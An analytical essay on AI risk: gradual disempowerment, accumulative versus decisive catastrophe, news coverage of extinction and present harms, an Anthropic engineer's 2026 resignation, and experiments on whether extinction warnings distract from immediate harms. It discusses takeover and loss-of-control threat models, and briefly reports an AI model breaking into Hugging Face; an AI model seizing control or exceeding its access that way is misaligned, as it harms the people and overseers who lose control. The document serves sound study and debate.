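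Experts usually treat dependence on AI and loss of control as distinct dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "loss of control" among AI's malfunctions and puts weakened critical thinking under a separate heading, "risks to human autonomy". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes Geoffrey Hinton telling CNN that his worries "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not think were "existentially serious".

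Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long warned that machines with badly chosen goals could take control. Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people want, so that they defer to people and let themselves be switched off. But *If We Succeed* (2022), a paper by Russell, warns that even people with such machines might become "a race of lotus eaters, progressively enfeebled", like the characters in Forster's story. A well-designed machine might make people do things for themselves, but people might choose to build slightly more helpful machines because exertion is tiring. The off switch would still work, but people who could no longer run a hospital or a power grid without the machines would be afraid to use it.

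### Why institutions serve people

In Russell's account, people lose control because they grow lazy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose it even without growing lazy. In their view, governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. They think it matters more that these institutions can't run without people. In a later post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit wrote that humans are "extremely useful to various social systems".

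Someone in a rich city can buy a coffee even though nobody has ordered farmers, shippers and baristas to provide it. The customer has money mostly because somebody needs their work. Even dictators need people to staff the police, and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. A machine that did nearly all mental work more cheaply than people would leave them little other work to move into. They would then earn and spend less, and their strikes would have less effect. A harmful industry could also use AI instead of persuading people to work for it.

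Competition makes the change hard to refuse. A company whose managers check every decision will be slower than one that lets AI do the hiring, buying and investing. AI workers don't sleep, and employers don't have to pay them a minimum wage or pay payroll tax on their work. A cautious manager may see the danger and still lose business to a less cautious rival. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries. People can lose influence this way without anyone intending it, and without AI systems having goals of their own.

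Kulveit and colleagues argue that although one institution may correct another, as when the state restrains companies, influence between institutions can also do harm. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that grow rich by replacing people could do the same. Culture might also offer less protection than it does now. Ideas that ruined the communities that held them have tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea however badly its human followers fared. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the process, because people use the values they get from it to govern everything else. It adds that social media algorithms have already changed elections and eroded trust on a large scale, but cites only one work, from 2014, as support.

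Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. The researchers compare people in that world to cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". They think this outcome could end in extinction.

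A gradual loss of control could still come soon. Andrew Critch, a researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, put the chance of extinction by this route at 50 percent and thought people would most likely hand over control between 2030 and 2040. The scenario assumes machines that can compete with people in almost every role, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. If Newport is right that such machines are far off, so are the final stages, but the early stages require only that AI be cheaper than people in many jobs.

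### A state that no longer lives on wages

Suppose a government raises $1,000 billion a year, with $600 billion from taxes on wages, $250 billion from taxes on purchases and $150 billion from taxes on company profits. Workers and shoppers supply 85 percent of its money, so it has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed.

Companies then replace most of their workers with AI. Wage taxes fall to $200 billion, and taxes on purchases fall to $150 billion because people have less to spend. The government makes up the difference by collecting $650 billion from AI companies, and it can pay every former worker an income.

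Nobody has to go hungry in this country, but workers and shoppers now supply only 35 percent of the government's money. Schools used to recover part of their cost through their pupils' future taxes, and now they recover little of it. If the AI companies threaten to move abroad unless ministers drop a safety rule, they put most of the budget at risk, while a strike by the remaining workers would put much less at risk. Kulveit and colleagues point out that paying people an income solves their poverty by making them depend on the state at a time when it has less need of them.

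Economists take the first half of this story seriously. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, write that AI "may gradually erode" the two main things governments tax, labor income and human consumption. They suggest that governments could at first rely more on taxing consumption, but might later have to tax autonomous AI systems directly if those systems use a growing share of resources themselves. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, calls the worry "likely overstated" and advises governments not to redesign taxes for a decline in wages that may never come. That advice is sensible if AI creates about as much work as it removes, which is the forecast in dispute.

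The second half of the argument, in which the state stops listening to its citizens, is based mainly on "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and says that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has given most citizens a comfortable life and little power. Comfort without power fits Kulveit's milder outcome better than poverty does. Norway is a harder case for the theory, because it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, so their example can't show what would happen if they stopped. It does support the paper's advice to tax AI use early, while governments still need their citizens.

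### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Kasirzadeh connects the two dangers differently. In a "decisive" existential catastrophe, an abrupt event from a single source, such as a superintelligence seizing resources, quickly does damage everywhere. In an "accumulative" one, many smaller disruptions from different sources each damage part of society. The damage then combines and weakens society until a further shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

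Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public argument almost impossible, hackers can break into home networks through internet-connected refrigerators and mirrors, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars that governments are too distrusted and too busy to stop.

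Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answers that today's world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic also showed that an interconnected world can recover from a severe global shock within a few years. The scenario makes it plausible that present harms could make a catastrophe worse, but it gives less reason to think they would make it permanent.

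Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both reject the choice between the two frames, but Kasirzadeh describes a society that breaks down, while Kulveit describes one that could run smoothly without needing anybody. Campaigners against deepfakes and surveillance will find more support in Kasirzadeh, and people worried about dependence will find more in Kulveit.

### From one person's dependence to a society's

Personal dependence means that an individual can't do without AI, while structural dependence means that a society can't go back to doing without it, even if most of its members want to. A country can have either without the other. Most drivers might be unable to find their way without satellite navigation, but the country could return to maps and road signs after a few difficult weeks. In another case, every accountant might still be able to do the books by hand while no firm could afford to employ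 one.

The experiments on fractions, colonoscopy and attachment to chatbots therefore provide little evidence for or against Kulveit's argument, in which people lose influence because machines undercut them. That could happen even if nobody lost any skills. Dependence may spread more easily from institutions to individuals than the reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect students and employers to stop investing in a skill once they believe AI will soon replace it, perhaps years before AI does.

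Personal dependence could still make structural dependence worse. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, presents an economic model in which people who make the effort to learn also add to a stock of general knowledge that everyone shares. If AI gives someone good enough personal advice, learning seems less worthwhile. Each person who stops making the effort loses little, but the shared stock shrinks. If the advice is accurate enough, and people cut back their effort readily enough, the stock eventually disappears, even though everyone still gets good advice. In this model, making AI more accurate beyond a certain point leaves people worse off.

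According to a summary by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, the model implies that there should be a temporary moratorium on AI agents, to let public knowledge recover, and then a permanent cap on their accuracy. A government would struggle to explain to a patient why it had kept an AI medical adviser less accurate than it could be. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, so it has no older people who might pass on what they know. Robbins argues that including them would change the model's conclusions about when knowledge collapses.

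Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, also find a threshold beyond which human ability collapses. In their model, making people do 20 percent of the work themselves preserves much of their ability, and occasional AI failures help because they force people to practice. They report that the model closely fits school test results from 15 countries. But test results change for many reasons, so a good fit does not show that handing work to AI caused the changes.

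Sharma and colleagues, whose study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found few severe cases, suggest another link. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. All four expect people to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with AI alone. Such a team might win because it is faster, even if its human members no longer put their own values into the work. In one example, a person who wants to save a forest but is short of time asks AI to write a comment for a public consultation, and the comment misstates the person's view. That person could still have written an accurate comment, but if thousands of people rely on AI this way, officials no longer learn what the public wants. The researchers also found that conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common between late 2024 and late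 2025, at least among those that users had rated, but they couldn't tell whether the chatbots or the people rating them had changed.

Lost skills and distorted comments make it harder for a society to turn back, but they do not make it impossible by themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over important decisions and have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. The paper adds that dependence does not necessarily lead to this.

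### Whether anyone could tell

Critics can fairly complain that Kulveit's account is hard to test. A booming economy and well-run public services would count against most predictions of disaster, but Kulveit and colleagues expect both in the milder outcome. They suggest measuring AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions, how much it spends without supervision, and the complexity of laws. These measures would be useful, but nobody knows what values should cause alarm, and laws were growing longer well before AI could write them.

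The second half of the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, whether the loss is permanent, is even harder to check, because a loss looks permanent only after people have tried and failed to undo it. Temporarily switching off one institution's AI would be better evidence than any of the proposed measures, but it would show only whether that institution could go back to working without it.

### Votes, property and revolt

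People might keep their influence even if nobody needed their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents, acknowledges that AI could come to control much of the economy but answers that people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Pensioners are good evidence for this view. Most no longer work or serve in armies, yet democratic governments treat them generously because they vote. However, human officials count those votes and human soldiers accept the result, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over many such jobs.

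If people owned the AI companies, they could live on the profits, but ownership seems to protect comfort better than power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, which again resembles the milder outcome.

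Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most thorough criticism of both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as "relatively static onlookers". Workers have resisted new machines before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may organize better than they did. Institutions in Europe, China and the United States also differ so much that a uniform worldwide loss of influence seems unlikely.

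The machine-breakers lost, as Jedlička partly concedes by calling their direct impact short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make revolt harder, because a government with automated police could predict unrest and would not have to worry about officers changing sides. But that applies only late in the process, and people can organize long before then, as American opponents of data centers have done. The outcome may depend on whether opposition grows faster than people lose the means to act on it effectively. If so, Kulveit and colleagues could help prevent the outcome they warn about by warning people early. Jedlička makes a related point, that the expectation of powerful AI may disrupt society before the AI does.

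### Whether one theory means one remedy

Treating the dangers as one could make it harder to see which remedy suits each. Kasirzadeh tries to avoid this by matching each kind of catastrophe with its own form of regulation. Central control of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation rules, would address sudden catastrophes. Many separate bodies would address those that build up over time by watching particular sectors and sharing what they find, as financial regulators do.

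These remedies may conflict. A state strong enough to inspect every data center could be harder for its citizens to restrain, and Kulveit and colleagues warn against fixing one institution by giving another too much power. They also argue that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough. It might even speed up the loss of control, since people hand over more to machines they trust. Their proposals include taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and making democratic procedures faster. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan".

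A shared name for the dangers can also hide what people are arguing about. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Guests who disagreed about extinction or jobs mostly differed in their forecasts or their views of cause and effect. Arguments about AI companions depended more on values and on what counts as a genuine relationship. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute companion-app founder Eugenia Kuyda's evidence that such apps reduce loneliness, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the right thing to measure. More evidence could narrow the disagreement about extinction, but probably not the one about companions, even if both sides called the danger "losing control".

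### A shared vocabulary and no news event

"Gradual disempowerment" has given people worried about superintelligence and people worried about AI's present harms a shared term. Writers on superintelligence had described something like it before. In 2002 Bostrom listed the slow erosion of humanity's core values among the existential risks, and in 2019 Christiano thought a "slow-rolling catastrophe" more likely than a sudden takeover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, now treats it as the default outcome even if engineers solve alignment. *I started with a workplace question* arrives at the term from a study of 299 employees at British organizations that had introduced AI tools. But Mowshowitz means superintelligent machines taking over the world's resources, while the workplace researcher started with AI's effects on employees, so they could agree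 on the term and still want quite different laws.

The idea is also difficult to report. In Entman's terms, it has a problem and some partial remedies, but the cause is competition among people who are mostly behaving sensibly, so there is hardly anyone to blame. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments keep rushing to rescue visibly failing sectors while people's influence over the economy slowly disappears. Journalists also tend to respond to visible events, such as a layoff or a teenager's death, which they can report on the day it happens, but nobody can name the day a ministry became unable to overrule its software. Regular statistics might help, as they do with unemployment, which is also a slow process but makes the news every month because governments publish a number.

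## What the news covers when it covers AI risk

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so journalists can report only what people predict about it, which should make it as hard to cover as gradual disempowerment. Yet critics from Crawford and Calo onward have complained that such predictions dominate public debate. Researchers have counted enough articles to test this complaint, at least for the years up to 2024.

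### How often the news mentioned extinction

The broadest count comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that described a harm or risk from AI and sort those risks into categories. An article that raised several risks could count in several categories.

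| Kind of risk | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election fakes, weakened journalism |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, harm to mental health, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | AI-generated child abuse material, sexual deepfakes |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control over AI |
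| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

About 7 percent of the articles on AI's risks mentioned an existential one. Discrimination appeared in 13.0 percent and privacy in 13.6 percent, each nearly twice as many. Discrimination might have received more coverage if nobody had been talking about extinction, but its share in this sample would have been at most about 20 percent. Even that assumes every article about existential risk took the place of one about discrimination, which is very unlikely, though campaigners would notice a difference of that size.

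Allaham and colleagues sorted risks by subject, not by date, so the other 93 percent of articles cannot be assumed to deal only with present harms. Economic risks were the largest subject, at about a quarter of the articles, and included forecasts of job losses as well as losses that had already happened. They also included a worry much like Kulveit's, that financial systems could become too complicated for anyone to understand, "potentially leading to a loss of control over the financial system". The researchers had another category for risks to do with structure and power, which may be the closest to gradual disempowerment, but they left it out of their results because GPT-4o found only about a quarter of the cases that they had found by hand.

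GPT-4o made many other mistakes. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the risks themselves and almost always agreed with each other, but the model chose the same category as they did in only 64 percent of cases. It did better on existential risk, where it identified 95 percent of the examples they had marked. But it put about 48 risks in that category when the researchers had put 38, so the true share of articles is probably a little below 7 percent. The instructions printed in the paper define existential threats as unequal access to AI. This looks like a copying error, and the model seems to have relied on the category's name instead.

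The researchers could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, and 43 percent of those they retrieved came from American outlets. People who pay for a newspaper may have seen a different mix of coverage. The figures are also old for such a fast-moving subject. Environmental risks appeared in fewer than 2 percent of the articles, but all the articles were published before data centers became an issue in the US midterm elections.

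### How little of it was about dependence

The cognitive category, at 14.2 percent, covers a mixture of risks, so its size does not show that journalists were paying twice as much attention to dependence as to extinction. Of the 1,060 risks that the researchers sorted by hand, only 10 concerned over-reliance on AI and 20 concerned mental or emotional harm, compared with 38 existential risks and 140 economic ones.

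*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team's second study, has a category closer to dependence, covering over-reliance, unsafe use and loss of human agency. This category was the least common of seven, appearing in 9.3 percent of 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. British outlets raised it most often, in 10.8 percent of their articles. Both studies used the same news database and the same months, so the second partly repeats the first, though GPT-4o matched the researchers' judgments much better this time. The second study gives no separate figure for extinction, because its category for unsafe AI systems also includes systems that work badly.

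People who complain that the press neglects present harms usually mean bias, surveillance or the treatment of workers. Up to 2024 those subjects got a fair amount of coverage. Journalists seldom wrote about dependence on AI, so people who think it is the main danger, such as Vallor and Eisikovits, had a stronger case when they asked for more coverage.

Coverage of some harms differed widely between countries. South African outlets wrote about economic and environmental harm in 44.6 percent of their articles on AI's risks, compared with 25.1 percent for Israeli outlets. Australian and British outlets wrote most about deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks.

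Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets often made different complaints under the same heading. Allaham and colleagues compared 7,893 articles from 69 outlets and found that right-leaning outlets raised discrimination or offensive content in 36.1 percent of their articles, compared with 24.9 percent for left-leaning ones. Left-leaning outlets described mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, and a facial recognition error that led to the wrongful arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant. Right-leaning outlets objected that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of color and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives.

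The two sides also worried about different kinds of dependence on AI. Left-leaning outlets wrote about doctors who accepted AI's output "without sufficient scrutiny", while right-leaning ones wrote about loneliness and the loss of human connection. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8 percent, a gap too small to make the subject partisan.

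### What ChatGPT changed

An earlier study shows that the amount of coverage and the share of it devoted to extinction can move in opposite directions. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*. The articles came from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, about a sixfold increase, although the paper's abstract calls it tenfold.

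The tone also darkened. The researchers used software to search the sentences that mentioned AI for words expressing danger, such as "risk", "attack" and "catastrophe". These words became about three times as common relative to everything else after ChatGPT. Two of the researchers then read 200 of the sentences containing such words from each period. Before ChatGPT, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them, and in many of the rest it was the solution, for example by detecting disease or fraud. Afterward, it was the source in about two-thirds.

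Sentences about existential risk increased from about 22 of the 200 to about 34. But mentions of other dangers increased faster, especially warnings of unspecified "AI risks", so the existential share of sentences that presented AI as a danger fell from about a third to about a quarter. A regular reader of these sites would still have come across extinction far more often than before, because there was so much more about AI to read. But a campaigner against fraud could say that extinction was getting a smaller share of the attention than before, and more ordinary dangers a larger one.

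The proportions in this study are higher than 7 percent partly because the researchers chose sentences that contained alarming words. Their sample also ended on May 31, 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, so it includes the letter calling for a pause but almost none of the reaction to the statement.

Opinion pages may have given extinction more space than news pages did. Of the 74 Swedish opinion articles that Bruinsma and colleagues sorted, 32 made no argument about risk, 31 argued about short-term risks and 11 about long-term ones. About a quarter of the articles that dealt with risk were therefore about long-term risks. Academics wrote most of those 11, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of them. No politician, campaign group or computer scientist in the sample wrote about long-term risk.

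Eleven articles from one country are weak evidence, but they suggest why critics and content analysts might disagree about how much people hear about extinction. A critic who mostly reads commentary by well-known professors will come across the subject more often than someone who reads business news. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, had co-written two of the 74 articles, one with a headline that translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", and a colleague classified both.

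### Why Adam Raine's death reached people

All of these studies give each article the same weight, however prominently it ran. McCombs and Shaw found their near-perfect match between voters and the press in the *major* news items, so a story's prominence may matter as much as the number of stories. Search data give some idea of which stories the public noticed.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. The researchers work mainly at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, peaking in late May 2023 when the extinction statement was released. The Bletchley Park summit that November hardly affected them.

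Searches for "AI suicide" peaked three times, each after news of a death: an unnamed Belgian man in April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III of Florida in October 2024, and Adam Raine in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the summit, until the press reported Raine's death and they rose.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the difference with two findings from psychology. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, and they remember things better when they can relate them to themselves. Most parents can imagine losing a child, and most adults remember feeling alone at sixteen, but hardly anyone has a memory that would help them imagine human extinction.

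The psychology explains why readers cared, but editors also needed something to print. Adam died in April, and the searches came in August, when newspapers were reporting on his parents' lawsuit. A lawsuit gives journalists a filing date, a defendant who must respond, documents to quote, and hearings that justify further stories. The Raines' complaint against OpenAI also came with a record of what the chatbot had written to their son. The extinction statement offered a single sentence and a list of signatures, and once reporters had covered those, they had little more to report until people signed another statement.

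The statement had famous names and an alarming subject, so fame and alarm are evidently not enough. Naming the person who died may not be essential either, since the coverage did not name the Belgian man and people still searched. Each death was a harm that had already happened to a particular person.

The search data have weaknesses. Someone frightened by the extinction statement might have typed "Hinton" or "is AI dangerous", whereas someone looking for a news story they had half heard would naturally type "AI suicide". Google also reports a search's popularity relative to other searches, not the number of people who made it, so a rise from almost nothing can look dramatic. The data stop in September 2025, weeks after searches for "AI regulation" rose, which is too soon to show whether the interest lasted.

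Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that when people easily recall a death, they can also misjudge how often such deaths occur. The large studies of chatbot users found that severe cases were rare. An accurate story about one boy can still give readers a poor idea of the risk to their own children, much as a story about one frightened engineer could mislead them about the risk to everybody.

### Coxon's resignation

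On the evening of September 8, 2026, Pacific time, the engineer Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

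Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this at about half past midnight Pacific time. Other colleagues called the posts "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also largely agreed with Coxon, but he released a plan for the company to keep developing AI. paddo concluded that Amodei and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts.

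The next day, Coxon gave an interview to CNN's Anderson Cooper, and even the celebrity press covered it. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summed it up by saying that we don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". The country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

The first post had more than 150 million views by September 10, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, a commentary in Fortune. Three days later, paddo put the total at 169 million. Zeteo's figure of 24 million must have been an early count. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it was certainly smaller. But Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, thought this was the first AI warning to go truly mainstream, partly because reporters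 in one of her group chats who never wrote about technology were asking for the first time what she made of "the impending AI apocalypse".

Insider status alone doesn't explain the attention Coxon's posts got, because insiders had spoken out before. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024, complaining about the company's attitude to safety. By paddo's count, Coxon's posts got 28 times as many views as Leike's, which would put Leike's at about six million. Leike was much more senior than Coxon, so rank can't explain the difference.

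Several other things might explain the coverage. Coxon wrote about everyone's death and gave a deadline for it. The company's head of alignment publicly agreed almost at once and added a probability. Speaking out had also cost Coxon money. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he left two months before his stock options would have vested.

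Forlini gives more weight to timing. OpenAI's model had broken into Hugging Face that summer, which gave people a concrete example of an AI system doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The public was also worried about data centers and jobs, and so perhaps readier to listen. Nobody can tell from a single episode how much each of these contributed. If Forlini is right about the hack, the extinction story spread partly because it was tied to an actual event, as the stories about chatbots and suicide were.

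### What journalists could check

Forlini also wrote one of the sharper criticisms of the episode, arguing that Coxon's post was vague and more likely to cause anxiety than change. Coxon named no project that governments could shut down, no leader who should resign and no law that would help, and included no emails or screenshots of the companies ignoring danger. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Two weeks after the resignation, the Irish Times columnist Linehan (2026) wrote about the coverage in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* According to the article's summary, the coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". Marcus and others objected that television had treated a forecast as expert testimony, and Marcus addressed his complaint to Anderson Cooper by name.

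Part of this criticism is fair. Coxon accused two companies of acting irresponsibly, and an accusation like that needs examples, such as the ones Adam Raine's father gave the Senate.

But Coxon's best-known sentence was about what "the people building AI" believe. Reporters could check that, and they did the same night, when Hubinger confirmed it under his own name. His admission that Anthropic had no plan is also a kind of evidence, arguably better than a leaked email. No reporter could check whether the people building AI are right. Screenshots wouldn't have helped, because they could show that executives ignored a warning but not that the warning was correct.

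The coverage did not always distinguish between the two claims. Coxon had written that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The headline on Forlini's article attributed the claim that "AI could kill us all by 2030" to Coxon himself, which turned his report of other people's beliefs into his own prediction. Forlini reported Hubinger's probability as a greater than 10 percent chance within the next decade, which runs to 2036. In paddo's summary it became over 10 percent "this decade", which many readers would take to mean by 2030. Numbers help warnings spread because they are easy to repeat, but people often leave out what the numbers measure.

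Numbers mattered less in the stories about suicide, because readers could understand what had happened to Adam Raine without a probability. An extinction warning has no victim yet, so its credibility depends on who gives it, how likely they say extinction is and when they expect it, and journalists have to report those details accurately.

### Whether other stories lost space

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded in 2025 that extinction was too remote from people's lives to hold their attention. Coxon's posts are a strong counterexample. Extinction can become a major news story if somebody with inside knowledge warns of it, gives it a date and loses something by speaking out. View counts don't show whether an audience of that size will sign a petition or change a vote.

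Critics ask what happened to the rest of the news. Editors who gave the evening to Coxon had less time for other subjects. They may have dropped stories about chatbots and teenagers, but they may equally have dropped stories unrelated to AI, such as football. The content analyses can't show which, because none includes an article published after October 2024, and polls taken since September measure readers' worries rather than news coverage.

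To find out, researchers would need to count the stories about present harms in a fixed set of outlets in the weeks before and after September 8. They would need to report the number of these stories as well as their share of coverage, and allow for stories tied to scheduled events, such as a court hearing or a school's first week back. It would also help to record which stories led the bulletin.

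Forlini's account suggests that they might find an increase. If worry about jobs and data centers made people readier to listen to Coxon, those subjects were an obvious choice for an editor who wanted a second story on AI that week. Forlini's article, published two days into the episode, mentioned both.

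## Whether worry about one risk lowers worry about the other

Counting articles can show what editors printed, but not whether a parent who saw Coxon on television became less worried about their child's chatbot. Long before the AI debate, psychologists were studying whether people care less about the environment when something else goes wrong.

### A fixed stock of worry, or worries that spread

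In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have only a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about the environment shrinks as other worries grow. The 2008 recession seemed to support this, because people became more likely to doubt that climate change was real or serious. If worry about AI works the same way, someone who becomes more afraid of extinction should worry less about lost jobs or biased software.

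It is also plausible that worry about one risk raises worry about another, because fear can make people more alert to other dangers. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* compares this idea, called "affect generalization", with the finite pool of worry and describes the evidence as mixed. It also mentions a third possibility, that people in an emergency deliberately give a slower danger lower priority. They could do that and still worry about it as much as before.

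The pandemic was an unusually good test because it gave almost everybody a large new worry at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the answers hardly changed. On the fourth, about how serious it was for "you and your family", the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent of respondents chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

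The topics people discussed changed much more. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 percent.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry. The study is some of the best evidence against the hypothesis, and Weber, who proposed it, was one of the researchers.

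Other studies have found mixed results. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports that concern about climate change fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic and rose in several other European countries. In one survey experiment, Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about the climate. That experiment measured support for policies, so distraction might lower that support even when people's worry stays the same.

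Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 adults in Ukraine by telephone in the autumn of 2023. Just over half said that the war had completely changed their lives, yet 49 percent of the whole sample were rather or very worried that they would personally suffer bad weather linked to climate change within three years. Without a survey from before the war, we can't tell whether the war reduced their concern, but the result does show that people can fear an invasion and the effects of climate change at the same time.

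AI differs from these cases because both dangers come from the same technology, and often from the same companies. That should make worry about one more likely to spread to the other. Someone who learns that a company can't control its newest model has a reason to doubt its other products. But the shared source could also make the two dangers compete more for attention. A news editor who would run stories about a virus and a flood side by side may want only one story about AI.

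### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part in more than one experiment.

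Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

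The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. *Capability* was whether AI could cause the outcome, *likelihood* was whether it would happen within ten years, and *impact* was how significant it would be if it did. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They decided that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second and used all three measures in the third.

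The headlines about extinction raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A change of this size would result if about one reader in four raised their rating by one point and the rest did not change theirs.

The distraction hypothesis concerns what the same headlines did to people's views of *immediate* harms. A minus sign in this table would support it.

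| Experiment | What people rated about immediate harms | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Second | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
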